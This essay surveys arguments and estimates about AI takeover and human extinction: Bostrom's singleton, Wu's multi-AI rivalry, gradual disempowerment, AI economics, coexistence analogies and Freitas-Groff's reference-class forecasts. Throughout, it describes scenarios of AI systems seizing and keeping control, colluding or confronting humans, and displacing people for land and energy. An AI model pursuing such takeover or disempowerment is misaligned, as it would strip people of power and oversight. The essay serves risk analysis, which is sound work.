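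An AI could take control without outcompeting bacteria or replacing people in every job, because control requires only the power to overrule people and the ability to keep that power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a route on which people hand important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose the ability to act for themselves, and permanently lose power. People could block this route politically, by keeping real decision rights, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. Some limits from earlier sections still matter, since an AI in control would need chips and electricity, and one flaw could disable all its copies.

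Partial disruption requires the least. The ecological limits do little to prevent it, though they help explain why other populations usually survive it.

*The Economics of p(doom)* separates takeover from extinction mathematically. Time starts at the moment of takeover, when everyone is still alive. If *m*(*t*) is the rate at which extinction threatens at time *t*, the chance that humanity survives until then is

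M(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

If the annual risk of human extinction stays at 1 per cent, extinction is eventually certain, and the average wait is 100 years. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, humanity has about an 87 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. AI has taken over in both cases, so a takeover does not require total dominance.

### The case for a single controller

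A defender could fall back on a weaker premise, that no AI could control everyone because rivals would always hold it back. Bostrom (2005) defends the opposite view in *What is a Singleton?* A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls major features of its territory, such as taxes and land allocation.

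A singleton can contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom's examples of singletons include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. A machine in charge might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise be almost undetectable. An ecologist surveying such a planet could find a different species in every niche and no sign of a takeover.

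Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. Human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies such as the League of Nations and the United Nations, both of which followed world wars. A large enough lead in AI could let one agency stop all others from catching up, and better surveillance could then make its position permanent. People might also want a singleton because it could end arms races and other problems that separate states struggle to solve.

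The historical trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely as empires broke up. Bostrom acknowledges that cryptography could make central control harder, and that people might resist a singleton if its costs outweighed its benefits. The argument from a technological lead is more serious because it does not depend on the historical trend.

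### The case for several rivals

In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) replies to several versions of that argument. One is that a leading AI would improve unusually fast because its parts, unlike employees, would not pursue private interests. Wu answers that if progress still took years, rivals would have time for breakthroughs of their own. Even if the leader kept its methods secret, others could discover them independently, and diminishing returns could slow the leader while they caught up.

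Even a breakthrough takes time to turn into power. German chemists split uranium in 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Wu points out that the bomb did not give the United States control of the world, and argues that rivals usually need less time to build a deterrent than a leader needs to dominate them.

The nuclear example is less reassuring than Wu suggests. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and never tried to conquer its rivals with them, but a different government might have. Wu's replies show that a single winner is not inevitable, which is all Wu claims, but not that one is unlikely. How likely one is depends largely on whether a small lead grows or shrinks, which depends on the growth law that AI development follows.

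People also disagree about whether natural selection would continue among very capable AI systems. If it did, competition would shape the future, even toward outcomes no agent wanted. Some argue that selection would stop because an AI could easily copy itself exactly. Others reply that exact copying doesn't guarantee that a system's goals would survive a redesign of how it reasons.

### Why rivalry might not protect people

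Wu thinks people would be safer with many AI systems than with one. An AI might protect people if their extinction would help its rivals more than itself, and people could recover some strength while the AI systems fought one another. Wu concedes that in the worst case people would still lose all their power.

Rivalry can make things worse for a bystander, as it did for whales. In the first half of the twentieth century, whaling fleets from several countries competed for the same animals. None controlled the others, and each had little reason to spare a whale that another could catch the next day.

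*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) suggests that rivalry between two AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests might lead one to confront humans first, to gain an advantage over the other. The two systems might also collude. People could try to play them off against each other, but this is hard to model, so nobody knows how well it would work.

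Having many AI agents does not by itself make people safe. According to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), spreading capability across many agents multiplies the points of failure and makes oversight harder. Distributed systems can be resilient, and competition can produce cooperation, but both outcomes depend on the rules and the starting conditions. Competition among AIs would therefore protect people only under rules that someone could enforce.

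The 2023 Scientific American opinion essay *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two hypothetical states run by AI systems, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to its people's pleasure. The other spends less on people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger, may take over its neighbour, and may eventually dispense with its own people.

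The strength of this pressure depends on how much supporting people slows growth. If the generous state grew at 4 per cent a year and its rival at 5 per cent, the rival would grow by a factor of 2.6 relative to the generous state in a century. If generosity reduced growth by only 0.005 percentage points, the rival would gain only half of one per cent over the same period. Supporting people might take a small share of a very rich AI economy's resources, but the burden would become large if they occupied land that was increasingly valuable to AI systems.

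The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). He argues that when people can flee to a rival AI, competition restrains each AI from taking everything they have. An AI with no rivals would still have an interest in what people produce, so, like a rational autocrat, it would not destroy them. Even an AI with no long-term stake might trade with people if they could withhold their future output. People do worse in each case than in the one before, but catastrophe is not certain in any of them.

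All these restraints depend on people producing something the AI wants. Suppose it could earn 60 units a year by taxing the people on a piece of land, or 100 by replacing them with a data centre. If it cared only about income and could remove them cheaply, it would replace them, however hard they worked. Thompson's argument is therefore strongest while machines still need human labour.

### Losing control without a fight

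People might also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms have to please customers, and most customers have money because they work. If AI systems did the work, firms would depend less on people.

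Competition drives the process, since companies that keep slow human oversight may lose customers to companies that don't. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Companies can then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to stop the next step. Selection for selfish AI agents would add to the danger, but this argument does not require it.

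The account of culture resembles the theory of disease. Harmful ideologies have always depended on human hosts, and societies ruined by an ideology tended to lose out to others. Kulveit and colleagues think this limited the worst ideologies. If AI systems could maintain and spread ideas themselves, they would act as a reservoir, and an ideology could survive the people it destroyed.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If people's incomes doubled while competition for land made food four times as expensive, they could buy only half as much food, even though the economy was booming. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could plausibly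 end in human extinction.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protests, new laws and changes in what people think of AI. How people interpret a technology affects whether they adopt it. Jedlička expects that merely anticipating very powerful AI could cause an abrupt social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity.

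Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, but people could resist and still end up powerless. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to overcome it. A country that restricted AI might also fall behind one that did not. Resistance would have the best chance while workers could still stop production by striking and governments could agree on limits that applied to all of them.

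### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Most species that have lived alongside humans still exist. Some people in online debates about AI conclude from this that even an AI with goals very different from ours would probably cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys. People protect the bees that pollinate their crops, swim away from jellyfish and seldom think about plankton. On this view, greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as killing, so it should not change how likely each one is.

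Mutualism is less reassuring when both sides want the same land. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels averaging 5 watts per square metre would produce 10,000 watts on that plot, about 100 times the power a human body uses. If an AI wanted the electricity, mutualism would protect the person only while that person did something for it that was worth more than the electricity. Farmers still find bees worth keeping because they have no cheaper way to pollinate many crops, but they stopped keeping most working horses when tractors arrived.

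Whether a stronger side avoids a fight depends on how much it would lose in one. Even a much weaker side can inflict heavy losses, and people could cut power lines or bomb data centres. An AI might prefer to share energy with them or find a new source. But greater ability can make conquest worthwhile. Whalers in sailing ships mostly left blue whales alone because the whales were too fast for them. Steam-powered ships and exploding harpoons removed that protection, and whalers then killed hundreds of thousands.

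An AI's indifference to people would be the weakest protection for them. Human indifference protects plankton because people have little use for most of the water plankton live in, but it did not protect forest animals when farmers wanted fields. An indifferent AI could also harm people through its waste, as cyanobacteria harmed other microbes by releasing oxygen.

The number of peaceful relationships is therefore weak evidence. Most species that humans leave alone live in places people do not want or eat food people do not eat. Animals that interfered with something people wanted are more relevant, and many of those fared badly.

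### Whether machines would want something else

People might be safe if machines had different needs. According to the Scientific American essay, new niches do not necessarily destroy old ones, since bacteria continued to thrive after plants and animals evolved. Machines do not need oxygen or organic food, and people might persuade them to settle elsewhere in the solar system.

*The Limits to AIs*, an essay by the chemist Ugo Bardi and the AI model Claude, applies Gause's results to this question. Bardi expects AI systems to compete with people for land by covering it with solar panels, but thinks that something like a treeline could separate them. On a mountain, trees shade out grass up to the height where the climate becomes too harsh for trees, and grass grows above it. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of ice-free land is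 poor for solar power but decent for people.

Space would attract AI systems even more. A solar panel in orbit near the Earth can receive 1,360 watts per square metre almost continuously, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. Bardi expects most AI systems to move to space eventually and leave much of the Earth to people.

The treeline comparison is imperfect because trees cannot grow above the treeline, while solar panels still produce power under clouds, as Bardi acknowledges. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would use deserts, cloudy plains and space. It would leave the plains alone only if panels there weren't worth building, or if it cared about the people living on them. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a spacefaring AI would eventually give up almost nothing by sparing it. But an AI that did not care about people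 might not give up even that much. And before it had built much in space, nearly all its resources would be on Earth.

An AI whose needs differ from those of humans can also be dangerous. A commenter on the online version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a study of forecasts about AI, suggested that an AI might remove oxygen from the air to stop its machines from corroding.

Even Bardi's hopeful future involves a great loss of human power. AI systems would mine most of the remaining minerals, while people would survive by recycling the ruins of their cities and might have to return to farming. The AI systems would in effect decide how much of the Earth people could keep. The arguments for coexistence are mainly reasons to doubt that AI would cause human extinction, and they give much less reason to doubt that it would control people.

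### Estimates from past cases

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Zach Freitas-Groff, 2023) estimates the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction by 2070, and the share of humanity's resources that it would control. It bases these estimates on reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the event being forecast.

For extinction, the estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 per cent. For control, they ranged from 5 to 60 per cent, with averages from about 16 to 26 per cent. These are the weighted averages for each class over fifty years:

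| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share under AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | – |

The last column mixes different measures. The 14 per cent for earlier inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms society, which Freitas-Groff uses in place of a share of resources. The 31 per cent for AI systems is lower than every fifty-year forecast he lists for that class, so it seems to be wrong. A simple average of those forecasts would be about 58 per cent, which would widen the gap between control and extinction.

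The choice of averaging method can greatly change the estimate. If one class implies a 10 per cent risk and another implies 0.1 per cent, their ordinary average is about 5 per cent, but their geometric mean, which gives more weight to small values, is 1 per cent. This is the main reason Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction differ by a factor of more than 100.

The choice of reference class matters even more. About half of very large animal species died out after humans arrived, which suggests a 50 per cent risk if AI resembles humans. But the other seven species of great ape apparently caused no extinctions, so the average across all eight is 6.25 per cent. Across about 450 species of primate, it is 0.11 per cent. The estimate depends on whether humans are a typical clever animal or the only relevant example, which is also the central dispute about the second species argument.

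The class of earlier inventions has a similar problem. Freitas-Groff started from a standard assumption for cases with little information. If *n* inventions once looked capable of causing extinction and none did, the estimated risk from the next is

1/(2 + 2n)

Counting ten broad categories of threatening invention gives an estimate of about 4.5 per cent, while counting the roughly 90 individual inventions gives about 0.5 per cent. The record is also subject to an observer selection effect, since nobody would be alive to count an invention that killed everyone.

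A commenter proposed other human species as a closer comparison, because their niches overlapped more with ours. Freitas-Groff replied that perhaps one of about 18 had died out because of *Homo sapiens*, or roughly 6 per cent. He attributed most of the losses to climate change and did not count species that disappeared through interbreeding. The figure would be much higher if *Homo sapiens* were blamed for more of those losses, since all the other human species are gone.

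Speed also seems to matter. Freitas-Groff reports that 62 to 80 per cent of very large animals died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11 to 26 per cent in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had longer to adapt to them. He sees this as a historical analogy for worries about a rapid rise in AI capabilities.

Freitas-Groff thinks AI is much more likely to take control than to cause human extinction, for several reasons. AI already looks set to do much of the work people do now. Humans, governments and companies have captured enormous shares of the world's resources without wiping out most of those around them. Inventions have transformed society several times, but none has caused human extinction.

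The two figures are hard to compare directly because one is a probability and the other is a share. A 20 per cent share could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of everything, or that it has a one-in-five chance of controlling everything. Freitas-Groff also said in the online discussion that "control" need not mean that people lose their autonomy. AI systems could manage most of the economy while people still told them what to do. He guessed very roughly that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10 per cent of our future.
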